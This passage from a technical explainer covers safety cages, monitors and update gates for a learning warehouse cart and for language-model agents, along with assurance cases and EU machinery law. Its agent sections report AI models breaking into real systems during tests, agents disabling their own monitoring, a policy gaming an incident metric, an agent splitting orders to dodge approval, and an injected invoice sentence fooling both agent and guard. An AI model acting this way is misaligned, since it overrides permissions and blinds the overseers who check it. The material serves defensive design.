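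In the same study's test with six small drones, all the methods avoided every collision. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they barely reacted to the update. The enlarged margin started at 8 metres and shrank to about 1 metre as data came in, ending up smaller than the margin measured once, which stayed at 1.31 metres. Starting with a wide margin and narrowing it with evidence reduces performance early on, but the loss needn't be permanent.

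### Sensors and timing

A new route can expose the cart's sensors to untested conditions. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare, which distorts camera images, and manhole covers, which cause false radar reflections. Fraunhofer describes a car driving into a cold, foggy valley, where the temperature drop throws off the sensor that measures how fast the car is turning.

Suppose an updated policy takes the cart through the cold store and its distance sensor fogs up, so that the sensor's error grows from 0.1 to 0.4 metres. The cage brakes at a reading of 1.5 metres, when the person may be only 1.1 metres away. Even on a dry floor, the cart could hit them at about 1.1 m/s.

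Besides checking that readings arrive on time, the cage can reject values outside a reasonable range, as Hobbs and colleagues recommend. A slowly drifting sensor passes both checks, so comparing it with a second sensor works better. The first sign of trouble is a growing difference between their readings.

A second sensor helps less if the two can fail together. If each misses a person once in 1,000 encounters, and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from fog that blinds both, they both miss the person about once in 10,000. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other things that supposedly separate sensors may share, including clocks, power supplies, calibration and training data. A laser scanner and a pressure-sensitive bumper have less in common than two cameras, so they are less likely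 to fail together, though they still can.

When a cage's own sensor fails, the right response depends on who else is in control. The F-16's ground-collision system doesn't start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, which makes sense because a pilot is on board. The cart has no pilot, so it should stop if the cage's sensor fails.

An update can also delay the cage's response. If the new policy uses a larger neural network and shares a processor with the cage, the cage may sometimes respond 0.3 seconds later. A system moving at 2 m/s travels another 0.6 metres in that time. The average response time can still look normal, so engineers should log the slowest responses. The separate processor that keeps updates out of the cage also prevents this delay, but it adds to the hardware cost.

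Restarts create another timing gap. If an update restarts the cage's computer while the cart is rolling at 2 m/s, and the restart takes five seconds, the cart travels 10 metres without the cage. Installing updates only when the cart is parked prevents this and requires only a short wait.

### A backup that can't cope

The cart's fallback is to stop. An updated policy might send it across the forklifts' main junction, where stopping would block traffic and could cause a collision.

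One documented failure happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, though it was caused by a change in the surroundings, not an update. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog, so some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire.

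Asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. An update could cause the same overload in the warehouse. Suppose 50 carts each ask a supervisor for help twice an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The supervisor gets 100 requests an hour and can handle 120. If a new policy makes each cart ask three times an hour, 150 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 30 every hour. After one hour, a new request waits 15 minutes.

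The signs are more requests and longer waits, both of which the gate can estimate from a trial run without control. One remedy is to let a cart enter a junction only if it has a clear way out. As long as the way out stays clear, the cart won't have to stop in the middle and block the junction, but carts will wait more often at the edge. The warehouse can also limit how many carts may depend on the supervisor at once. The rest of the fleet then has to park somewhere harmless, as Waymo's cars did when the company paused its service and had them pull over.

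### Harms that no limit mentions

A distance limit keeps a car away from people and objects it has detected. When a school bus is letting children off, the limit still allows the car to drive around the bus if there is plenty of room on every side, even though a child who hasn't appeared yet could step into the car's path.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, first investigated Waymo's school bus incidents after a video from Atlanta. Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating the affected cars on November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and opened a query into whether the fix was adequate.

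The query isn't a finding, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. A majority of incidents also doesn't show that the rate rose, because the rate depends on how many school buses the cars met before and after the fix. Still, the case shows that signs of an unlisted harm are likely to come from outside the machine. A cage can't log an intervention for a rule it doesn't have, so the operator needs outside reports, such as complaints, bystanders' videos and near misses noted by staff. The remedy is a new limit, which prevents only that harm, and only if the machine recognises the situation.

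Actions that are each allowed can add up to harm. Suppose that each time a cart passes, there is a one in 100,000 chance that someone stumbles into its side, which no braking rule can prevent. If carts pass the returns benches ten times a day, 250 days a year, there will be an average of one such accident every 40 years. If an update sends them past the benches 500 times a day, the average rises to more than one a year. The cage doesn't intervene, because each pass is as safe as before.

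*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends limiting retries, because small failures can add up to wear, delay and extra work for people. The case for concern about this build-up rests more on argument and arithmetic than on recorded accidents. The build-up shows as a rising total, such as passes per bench or attempts per delivery, which can be capped. A cap stops the build-up but leads to longer routes or abandoned deliveries, and someone has to think of the quantity before it can be capped.

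### Driving at the limit all day

The old policy began slowing down 3 metres from a pallet. The new one has learned to save time by holding 2 m/s until the cage brakes at 1.5 metres. The drone policies that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with small penalties came to rely on their filter in much the same way.

Under the old policy, a small error in the limit did no harm. Suppose wear has reduced the braking to 1.7 m/s². A cart that slows early never needs its full braking, so it still stops comfortably. Under the new policy, the cart needs full braking at every pallet, and in the worst case it reaches the pallet still moving at about 0.8 m/s. The brakes haven't changed since last week, but the new policy no longer leaves the spare distance that hid the wear.

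If the cart starts to slow down at 1.5 metres instead of 3 while deliveries increase, the policy is probably relying on the safety cage. Engineers can retrain the policy with a larger penalty, but the next update may undo that.

A sturdier fix is to add a second, outer limit inside the protected cage. At 2.5 metres, the cage could begin braking at 1 m/s² and keep the hard braking in reserve. The policy could then rely on the outer limit routinely. Braking this gently adds about half a second per stop, and 2.5 metres would also be enough for stopping in the wet aisle.

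### A measure the policy can influence

The operator's third performance limit allows at most 15 runs in 500 in which someone has to step out of the cart's way. Suppose each delivery is one run and someone has to step aside in 21 of 500, which breaks the limit. If an updated planner splits each delivery into three short runs, the same 21 incidents are spread over 1,500 runs. That is 7 in 500, so the cart now meets the limit even though the packers are no safer.

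The planner doesn't have to intend to cheat. Short runs might earn more reward, or a policy that reverts after bad results might last longer if it happens to produce fewer recorded bad results. A delivery target has a related weakness because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes, a completion rate combines tasks done safely with tasks done through unsafe behaviour. The danger to performance limits on caged machines is supported here by argument rather than by a documented case.

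This failure shows when a measure improves but independent evidence doesn't. For example, the recorded incident rate might fall by two thirds while a ceiling camera shows packers jumping aside as often as before. Counting incidents per hour that people spend in the aisle would prevent the policy from lowering the rate through short runs. A ceiling camera is harder for the policy to affect than the cart's own camera, but it costs money, and staff may object to it. The policy could also shift incidents to a corner the camera doesn't cover, so these remedies make the failure rarer but don't eliminate it.

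### A cage that people switch off

Suppose the new route passes a stack of pallets in shiny plastic wrap, which causes false readings in the laser scanner. False stops rise from 2 to 40 per shift. Rueß and Burton note that wrongly triggered emergency braking can itself cause severe harm, and here a forklift might be following close behind. The supervisor isn't allowed to shorten the cage's distance, so the quickest way to end the false stops is to tape over the scanner.

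The designers of the F-16 system took this risk seriously. They required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and third to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, which puts the main purpose last, was critical to getting the system accepted. Pilots can also choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying. The low-flying mode gives less protection but is better than having the system off.

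For crowded spots in the warehouse, the manufacturer could offer a similar choice, a close-working mode that holds the cart to 0.5 m/s. Since a slower cart needs less room to stop, this mode could shorten the limit for stationary objects to 0.3 metres without weakening the guarantee. The supervisor would get fewer false stops, though the cart would take longer to get past. Tampering would be less tempting, and the daily test with the cardboard figure would detect the tape.

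False stops should also have their own performance limit, so that a policy that causes 40 a shift is sent back for retraining before anyone loses patience. If the cage is too cautious, the people responsible for it can change it openly. After the power cut, Waymo decided that its confirmation requests dated from a more cautious early stage, and gave its cars information about outages so that they could proceed "more decisively". This change may well be an improvement, but it needs at least as much testing as a new policy because it relaxes a precaution across the whole fleet at once.

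## Limits on AI agents built from language models

Most of the cart's limits came from physics, but a software agent has no brakes or stopping distance. In an agent built on a language model, the model reads a request, picks a step and calls a *tool*, a function that searches files, sends messages, runs programs or spends money. It then reads the result and picks the next step. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions, memory or code, so they pose the same problem as a cart that retrains itself overnight.

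Suppose the warehouse uses such an agent for purchasing. The agent watches stock levels, orders packing materials, writes to suppliers and checks their invoices. As with the cart, the most durable limits are those outside the part that changes, but fewer of them are proven to hold.

### Software equivalents of the cage

| On the cart | For the agent | At the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| closed aisle | permissions | it can read orders but not payroll |
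| barrier beside the walkway | isolation | its programs run on a machine with no route to the internet |
| speed governor | spending and rate limits | $500 an order, $2,000 a day, 20 emails an hour |
| check on each proposed action | check on each tool call | it can order only from listed suppliers |
| braking while there is still room | approval for irreversible steps | a person confirms before it deletes records |
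| backup controller | suspension and handover | a human buyer takes over the open orders |

The spending limit is the closest to the original. If the bank enforces it, the agent can't spend more than $2,000 a day, whatever it proposes. The earlier proof also applies, because the safe set contains every state in which the day's total is at most $2,000, the bank refuses any order that would exceed it, and buying nothing is always safe.

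The daily spending limit has to allow for the delay before someone checks the agent's orders. With a limit of $2,000 a day, an agent that goes wrong on Friday morning can waste $6,000 before anyone looks at the orders on Monday morning. A $500 limit on each order is not enough by itself, because the agent could place a hundred orders of $499 and spend $49,900. The daily limit should apply to the bank account rather than to each agent. Otherwise, if the agent could start ten helper agents with their own daily budgets, the helpers could spend $20,000 a day between them.

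### Where the comparison breaks down

Most harms are harder to measure than money. The cart's cage could calculate where the cart would be after the next step because braking follows a known equation. No equation predicts what a supplier will do after receiving an email that says "please hold the remaining deliveries". The check can confirm that the agent is allowed to email this supplier, but it can't predict whether the warehouse will run out of tape as a result.

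Without a model of consequences, engineers usually can't compute a safe set either. The cart's grid had 18 states, whereas the agent's state includes every file, message and account it can affect. Permitted actions that are harmless alone can also cause harm together. For example, the agent might read customers' addresses with one tool and publish them on a web page with another. Twenty tools make 190 pairs to check, and if the agent writes another twenty, there are 780. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists such combinations among the ways a growing tool library becomes dangerous. Engineers can restrict the sequences they think of, much as a shield can require a horn before a blind corner. They might require the agent to get approval before publishing anything after it has read customer data.

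Finally, the agent often has no harmless way to stop. If it is moving stock records to a new database and someone halts it halfway, some items may appear twice and others not at all. Stopping can also come too late. OpenAI's guide for developers who use its models, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the company's monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

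Engineers can sometimes create a safe stopping point by delaying the irreversible part of an action. Deleted records can stay in a recoverable folder for 30 days, and payments can wait until the next morning. The delay slows the agent but gives people time to notice a mistake.

### A boundary that was left open

Isolating an AI agent works only if the isolation is configured correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the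 company nor the partner that built the tests knew the connection was open.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The boundary was stated only in the instructions, so it did not prevent any of these actions.

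Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now wants the isolation verified before every test and access keys kept outside the test environment. A separate program watches for escape attempts and blocks them before the tool call runs. The warehouse could run a simpler check, similar to testing the cart with a cardboard figure. Before each session, a small program on the agent's machine would try to reach an outside address, and the agent would start only if the attempt failed.

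An agent's means of stopping also needs testing. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It then issued a command to abort the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside party's system. The session ended only when the model reached its limit on tokens, the units of text that developers use to set such limits.

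Even a correctly configured boundary can fail. The July report on these incidents contrasts them with an escape by OpenAI's models, which broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. An update that makes an agent better at finding such flaws may weaken its isolation, whereas a software update can't make the cart strong enough to move a steel barrier. Anthropic recommends that testers first have each model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. The warehouse should repeat this test whenever the agent gets a new model.

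### Limits that depend on cooperation

Many limits on agents are requests. The same rule can take either form:

| Purpose | Enforced from outside | Dependent on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| stay offline | the machine has no connection | the instructions forbid going online |
| limit spending | the bank declines the payment | the agent keeps a running total |
| get approval | the bank holds the payment until a person confirms | the agent asks when a step seems risky |
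| stop | a supervisor cancels the agent's credentials | the agent finishes when told to |

The limits in the middle column don't depend on the model's compliance, as those in the last column do, but they work only if the agent can't get around them.

Compliance can be good. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with small additions and measured how often the model still acted against the real company's system:

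| Addition | Still acted |
|---|---|
| none | 69% |
| a record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| a notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| a forceful note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% |

The model had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but a clear prohibition did. Mythos 5, by contrast, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, and stronger hints that they were real barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

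Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test, in which the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The testing software was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so rates in ordinary use would probably be lower. But models from one developer differed so widely that there is good reason not to assume a new version will respect an instruction just because the old one did.

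Instructions are still worth writing well, since doing so takes almost no effort. Anthropic advises operators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may turn out to be false. It also advises checking that a task is possible, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

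The agent's records and alarms should also be kept where it cannot change them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents built on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

### A guard with the same blind spots

A fixed rule can't be used to tell whether an email is misleading, so developers often use a second language model as a guard. It reads the agent's proposed action and decides whether to allow it. This helps, but if both models have similar training, an input that misleads the agent may also mislead the guard.

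Suppose a supplier's invoice contains the sentence "The manager has already approved this payment". If 10 in 100 such invoices fool the agent, and the guard misses 8 of those 10, then 8 in 100 still get through. The guard adds little here because text that fools the agent usually fools the guard too.

Anthropic's assessment describes a monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The record included the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

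Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor reacted only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. An operator could run the guard twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

The warehouse can avoid this problem for payments by using a program that compares the amount with $500 and the account number with a list of suppliers. The program doesn't read the invoice's sentences, so their wording can't affect its decision. The warehouse should use such rules wherever possible and can leave the remaining decisions to the language-model guard.

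### When the agent changes itself

*I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (Alglave, 2026) distinguishes between bounded agents, whose tools and permissions are fixed in advance, and adaptive agents, which may extend themselves within explicit rules. Bounded agents are easier to control, though Alglave considers even them hard to control today. If the warehouse wants the agent to learn, it has to control what the agent retains.

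Suppose the purchasing agent needs $800 worth of boxes. Orders over $500 need approval, so it places two orders of $400. The damage ends there if the agent forgets the trick, but if it saves the note "split large orders to avoid delays", it will do the same next month, and other agents that share its notes may copy it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a coding agent stores a way around a permission check as a reusable skill, and proposes four controls for such systems.

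#### Boundaries on what may change

Gong and colleagues would let an agent propose new skills but not edit its security tests or extend its permissions. They also want limits on which information may influence an update. A false memory that someone gave permission can lead to unauthorised actions, so a supplier's email shouldn't become a standing rule just because it once helped the agent.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that a narrow, completely fixed set of permissions eventually prevents a useful agent from doing its work, or produces so many requests for confirmation that people tire of reading them. It proposes letting the agent's permissions grow up to a ceiling fixed when the user first authorises the agent. With a ceiling of $500, the purchasing agent might start with orders of up to $100 and have its limit raised to $300 after months of good results.

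*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes two conditions that must each hold. Each change must be of a kind the original authorisation allows, and each effect must stay below the ceiling. An agent that rewrites its payment program without permission breaks the first condition, even if it then pays only $20. If it pays $600, which is above the ceiling, it breaks the second, even if it has changed nothing.

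The permission system also has to detect changes to the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests computing a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions, model, tools and memory, and tying its credentials to that fingerprint. Any change invalidates the credentials until someone authorises the new version. But even rewording a note changes the fingerprint, and an agent that saves 30 notes a day would need 30 new authorisations a day. The warehouse could hold the notes back and review them together once a week, but the agent would then learn more slowly.

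#### Checks before a change takes effect

A proposed change should stay separate from the working agent until it has passed the update gate. Gong and colleagues recommend testing it together with the tools and skills that will use it, because a change that is safe alone can be dangerous in combination.

They also measure whether the selection process favours risky changes. Suppose the agent proposes two ways to speed up ordering. In tests, one leads to a harmful action in 10 per cent of runs and the other in 30 per cent, an average of 20 per cent. If the gate selects only for speed and always picks the second, selection raises the risk 10 percentage points above that average. The warehouse can calculate this only if it also keeps and tests the rejected proposals.

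Selection can also work against safety tools. An agent that keeps whatever is fastest may drop a tool that double-checks prices, because the tool slows it down. Dangerous tools tend to stay if they are useful. Expiry dates on permissions help because someone then has to justify renewing each one.

#### Approval that the change can't alter

Whoever proposes a change shouldn't be able to approve it. This matters most for changes to the approval process. Suppose the agent proposes that updates labelled "minor" should skip the tests. If that change takes effect, the agent can avoid testing any later update by labelling it "minor". Gong and colleagues therefore want such changes approved by an authority that the update can't modify or replace. At the warehouse, this could be a manager, provided the agent's software can't issue the manager's approval. Gong and colleagues add that a different verifier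 isn't necessarily independent if it has the same blind spots.

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a working system with a similar separation. Its agents may report that a task is complete, but a verifier with read-only access to the work decides whether to accept the report, and it refuses unclear cases. A second checker only gives advice. Of the 518 cases it would have blocked, only two should have been blocked. If it had a veto, then, as with a cart that keeps stopping for shiny plastic, the false alarms would have given people a motive to switch it off.

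#### Recovery that follows the traces

Each accepted change needs a record of where it came from, what evidence supported it, who approved it, which permissions it affected and what now depends on it. With these records, if the warehouse finds the note about splitting orders, it can look for skills and other agents that used the note, suspend them and test them again. Gong and colleagues warn that such records show only where a fault could have spread, and that the fault may return once the agent resumes learning. The order-splitting trick probably would return, because the approval delay that made it attractive would still be there.

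Designing a recovery procedure is easier than showing that it works. Nguyen and Tran's system had one, but they couldn't say how well it worked because no real case had required them to undo a change. A warehouse should rehearse recovery by planting a harmless false note and trying to remove everything derived from it.

### A new tool without new authority

For agents that write their own tools, Wei and colleagues state the principle that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". They also explain why people want such agents. In a simulated office task, an agent wrote tools to process spreadsheets from different regions. This cut its tool calls on the first task from 13 to 3, but the task took 55 per cent longer. The agent began to save time and computing with the second task.

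The purchasing agent has a similar job. It may read the invoices folder and write to the reports folder, but it may not open payroll files, go online or make payments. To save time, it writes a tool that matches invoices with deliveries. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running self-changing agents, shows how to keep the tool within those permissions:

1. The agent writes the program in an isolated space. The program has no direct access to files, the network or the bank.
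2. The tool goes through the update gate, which tests it on old invoices.
3. The system registers the tool. This adds it to the list of things the agent can call but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.
4. Whenever the tool needs a file or service, it has to ask through a single entry point, which applies the same checks as for the agent's other tools.

Suppose the finished tool makes these requests:

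| Request | Agent's permission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| read March invoices | yes | allowed |
| write a list of mismatches to the reports folder | yes | allowed |
| read payroll to find out who signed for a delivery | no | refused |
| pay the invoices that match | no | refused |

The last two requests needn't be malicious. Paying a correct invoice is an obvious next step, and the agent may have added it to be helpful. If the warehouse likes the idea, a manager can grant a separate permission with a spending limit and an end date, but the quality of the program is not a reason to grant it automatically.

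The agent could still gain authority through the tool it calls. If the tool runs with the rights of the administrator who installed it, the agent can read payroll by calling it. The system should therefore check the rights of the agent that makes the call, not those of the person who installed the tool.

The reverse can also happen if the accounts department's agent, which is allowed to make payments, borrows the tool. The payment request that failed before would then succeed. A safer rule gives a borrowed tool only the permissions that its author and its user share. The purchasing agent can read invoices and write reports, and the accounts agent can read invoices and make payments, so the borrowed tool can only read invoices. The accounts agent then has to make each payment itself, through the usual checks.

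## Judging the whole: assurance cases, standards and law

A warehouse operator with a safety cage, performance limits and an update gate may still have to convince an inspector, an insurer or the company's own safety manager that they are enough. That person will want to know why it is acceptable to run a cart this week that will have a different policy next week. Engineers usually answer with an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the reasons for believing it, the evidence for each reason, and the assumptions the argument depends on.

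### A safety case for the cart

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), provides a pattern for such cases. The university issued version 1.1 in July 2026. The top claim is that the machine is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. To support it, the argument has to show that the machine is safe within the operating conditions its makers defined and that it remains safe if it ends up outside them.

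To support the first half, the makers show that they have found the hazardous scenarios and specified a way of operating that deals with them, and that the design follows this specification. They also have to argue that they did this work well. For example, they need to give reasons to think their list of hazards is complete enough, because without those reasons the list isn't evidence of safety.

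Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, so the warehouse has to supply one. Suppose it decides that a cart may injure someone at most once in 10 million runs. Fifty carts make about 1.3 million runs a year, so this allows roughly one injury every eight years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the carts meet this limit, just by counting injuries, the warehouse would need 30 million runs without one. That would take 23 years, and the policy changes every week. The assurance case therefore has to rely mostly on the cage.

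The top claim might be that the cart is safe enough to carry goods at up to 2 m/s in the listed aisles of this warehouse, now and after every update. Five sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The distance limits are long enough | hazard analysis, stopping-distance calculation, braking tests | braking of at least 2 m/s², people walking no faster than 1.4 m/s | still valid, because the calculation doesn't involve the policy |
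| 2. The cage enforces the limits | proof, software tests, daily test with the cardboard figure | accurate sensor, separate processor | still valid if the cage's files are the same, which a digital fingerprint can confirm |
| 3. The cart stays where the assumptions hold | enforced list of aisles and loads, braking records | floors and loads resemble those in the tests | expires |
| 4. Harms that the cage can't prevent are rare enough | results from the update gate, counts of dropped loads and wrong deliveries | the simulator and test cases resemble the warehouse | expires |
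| 5. If one of these claims fails, the cart slows or stops in time | performance limits, rehearsed rollback | alarms work, and the stored policy still suits the building | procedures remain valid, but alarm settings and the stored policy need checking |

An ordinary safety case lacks the last column. Without it, an assessor can't tell whether a piece of evidence describes the cart as it is now or a policy that the warehouse deleted in March.

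Suppose this week's update sends the cart through the wet aisle. The first two sub-claims are unaffected, but the third has expired. When the engineers renew it, they find that the wet floor halves the cart's braking, which makes the top claim false. They can reject the update, or they can set the cage to keep the cart out of the aisle and add that restriction to the list of assumptions. They can see from the case which sub-claim to check, and they don't need to repeat the proof.

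They would miss the problem if they had described the operating conditions too coarsely. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose makers list "walls" and "doors" but not their materials. A laser scanner may not detect a translucent door, so the list looks complete but omits the property that matters. "Floor" is too coarse for the cart in the same way. But splitting every feature into ever finer types produces too many combinations to analyse, so engineers have to choose the distinctions that affect braking, sensing or people's behaviour.

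The York guidance has two relevant gaps. Its activities end when the machine enters service, although its top claim covers the machine's whole life. It also doesn't explicitly cover several machines working together. A warehouse that followed it exactly would have a good case for the first policy in a single cart. The operator would still have to add the last column of the table, the name of the person who renews each expired claim, and an argument about what happens when 50 carts meet at junctions.

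### How the burden of proof depends on the update

Not every change puts the same claims at risk. Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types according to their effect on safety and on the safety case. They illustrate the types with a water heater that becomes dangerous if its outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds. The same types apply to the cart:

| Type | Example on the cart | What the safety case must show |
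|---|---|---|
| 0 | an update to its voice messages | the change can't interfere with any safety-critical function |
| I | a choice among ten driving profiles, all tested in advance | every profile is safe in all the operating conditions, and the cart can use no others |
| II | a choice among ten profiles, some of which are safe only on dry floors | the conditions for the chosen profile hold now, and the cart can cope if they stop holding |
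| III | a newly trained driving policy | the method for judging new policies is suitable, and monitoring will catch what it misses |

Engineers write the safety case once for the first two types, but for the other two, part of it changes while the machine is in use. When a Type II cart switches to a dry-floor profile, it has to record the measurements that justified the switch and the fact that it may no longer enter wet areas. With Type III, the case gains test results for each new policy, and the operator has to keep monitoring measures such as how often the machine comes close to a limit. In the heater example, the system resets its controller if the water has spent more than a minute of the past hour within 5 per cent of the dangerous temperature.

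An adaptation's type depends on what the program can change, not on whether it uses machine learning. If a learning program only chooses among ten profiles that engineers have shown to be safe everywhere, the adaptation is Type I, because a bad choice can make the cart slow but not dangerous. If the program creates its own profiles, the adaptation is Type III. Operators can therefore reduce how much they have to prove by letting the cart learn which approved profile to use before they let it create new ones.

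With an independent safety monitor, even a new neural network can count as a Type 0 change, and Diemert and Weber say they would probably recommend a monitor for a real heater. This is the strongest argument for a cage from an assessor's point of view, but it is easy to misapply. The argument for non-interference has to cover the cage's assumptions as well as its code, as the wet aisle shows.

The cage also covers only some of the harms. Weekly retraining may be close to Type 0 for collisions, but it is Type III for falling loads, because nothing outside the policy prevents it from stacking boxes badly. Strictly, the whole update then belongs in the higher type, but sorting the harms separately still shows the engineers where they need new evidence every week. The taxonomy also needs more testing. Diemert and Weber tried it only on the heater and acknowledge that it may leave out types of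 adaptation or require too much or too little.

### What the standards ask

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is one of the three documents that come closest to describing a cage around a learning system. It covers artificial intelligence and functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must act correctly to prevent harm. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that supervises equipment under AI control. The cart uses the second arrangement. If the supervisor keeps the equipment within limits that engineers have shown to be safe, the safety argument can rest mainly on the supervisor.

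ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, explains how to include machine learning in the ordinary risk assessment for machinery. It covers learning systems designed to act within specified limits. It excludes systems designed to go beyond such limits with unpredictable effects, as well as AI in the safety system itself. It would therefore cover the cart's driving policy as long as the cage keeps the cart within its limits, but not a neural network that detects people for the cage.

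Both documents are technical reports, which offer guidance but contain no requirements. A supplier can't be certified against them, so an assessor should ask what the supplier did. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to succeed the first report, and it is meant to set requirements.

Aviation has gone further with ASTM F3269, a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft that contain complex functions. It first appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision widened its scope. An applicant who shows that the monitor and recovery functions are dependable enough for the hazard can then use a complex function that nobody could verify to the same level. The Simplex architecture separates functions in the same way. Meeting the standard helps support the first two sub-claims in the cart's case, but it doesn't establish that an updated policy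 will keep the machine within the conditions the monitor was built for.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, some of this becomes law under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

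The most relevant part is section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems. Some of its rules apply to all machinery and others only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. In the European Union's consolidated text of May 2026, the main ones for the cart are:

| Requirement | Applies to | At the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning | all machinery | no update may shorten the braking distance, and the supervisor may tighten limits only where that is safe |
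| The manufacturer enables a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload | all machinery | the cart records every new version of the cage |
| The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space" | self-evolving machines | the manufacturer lists permitted aisles and jobs, and the cage enforces them |
| The machine records data on safety-related decisions by its safety software, and keeps them for one year | self-evolving machines | the cage logs what it measured and why it braked |
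| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe | self-evolving machines | staff can stop the cart and restore an earlier policy |

These rules fit a cage well. The first is close to the "tighten only" rule for operators, and the third requires the manufacturer to define the boundary that an updated policy might cross. But a vaguely described boundary can allow unsafe behaviour. If the manufacturer defines the movement space as "the warehouse", for example, a policy that takes a shortcut through the wet aisle stays within the boundary.

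The manufacturer's risk assessment must also include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, extend this to software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. A later change counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law.

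Planned weekly retraining can therefore go ahead without a new assessment each time, provided the original assessment covered it. If the warehouse connects its own training program, and the new policy drives among forklifts where people then need barriers, the warehouse takes on that duty itself. Because a manufacturer has some incentive to describe its planned updates broadly, assessors should ask which specific hazards it considered. A description such as "the software may improve over time" doesn't identify any.

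#### Whether a frozen model counts

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", though whether a product counts as self-evolving affects who must check it. Gowling WLG's *UK machinery legislation* explains that two new categories always need third-party assessment: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. For some other risky products, the manufacturer may do its own assessment if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance). The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) describe the same division.

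Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that a neural network the cage uses to detect people is self-evolving even if the manufacturer trained it once and then froze it. It interprets regulators' concern as being about unpredictable behaviour that comes from training, which remains after training stops. Under this interpretation, most machine learning in safety components would need an outside assessor.

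The other reading is that a model stops evolving when its parameters stop changing. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. The wording supports this, because "self-evolving" would add little if all machine learning already qualified. The passage on risk assessment also refers to evolution during the machine's life, which a frozen model doesn't undergo.

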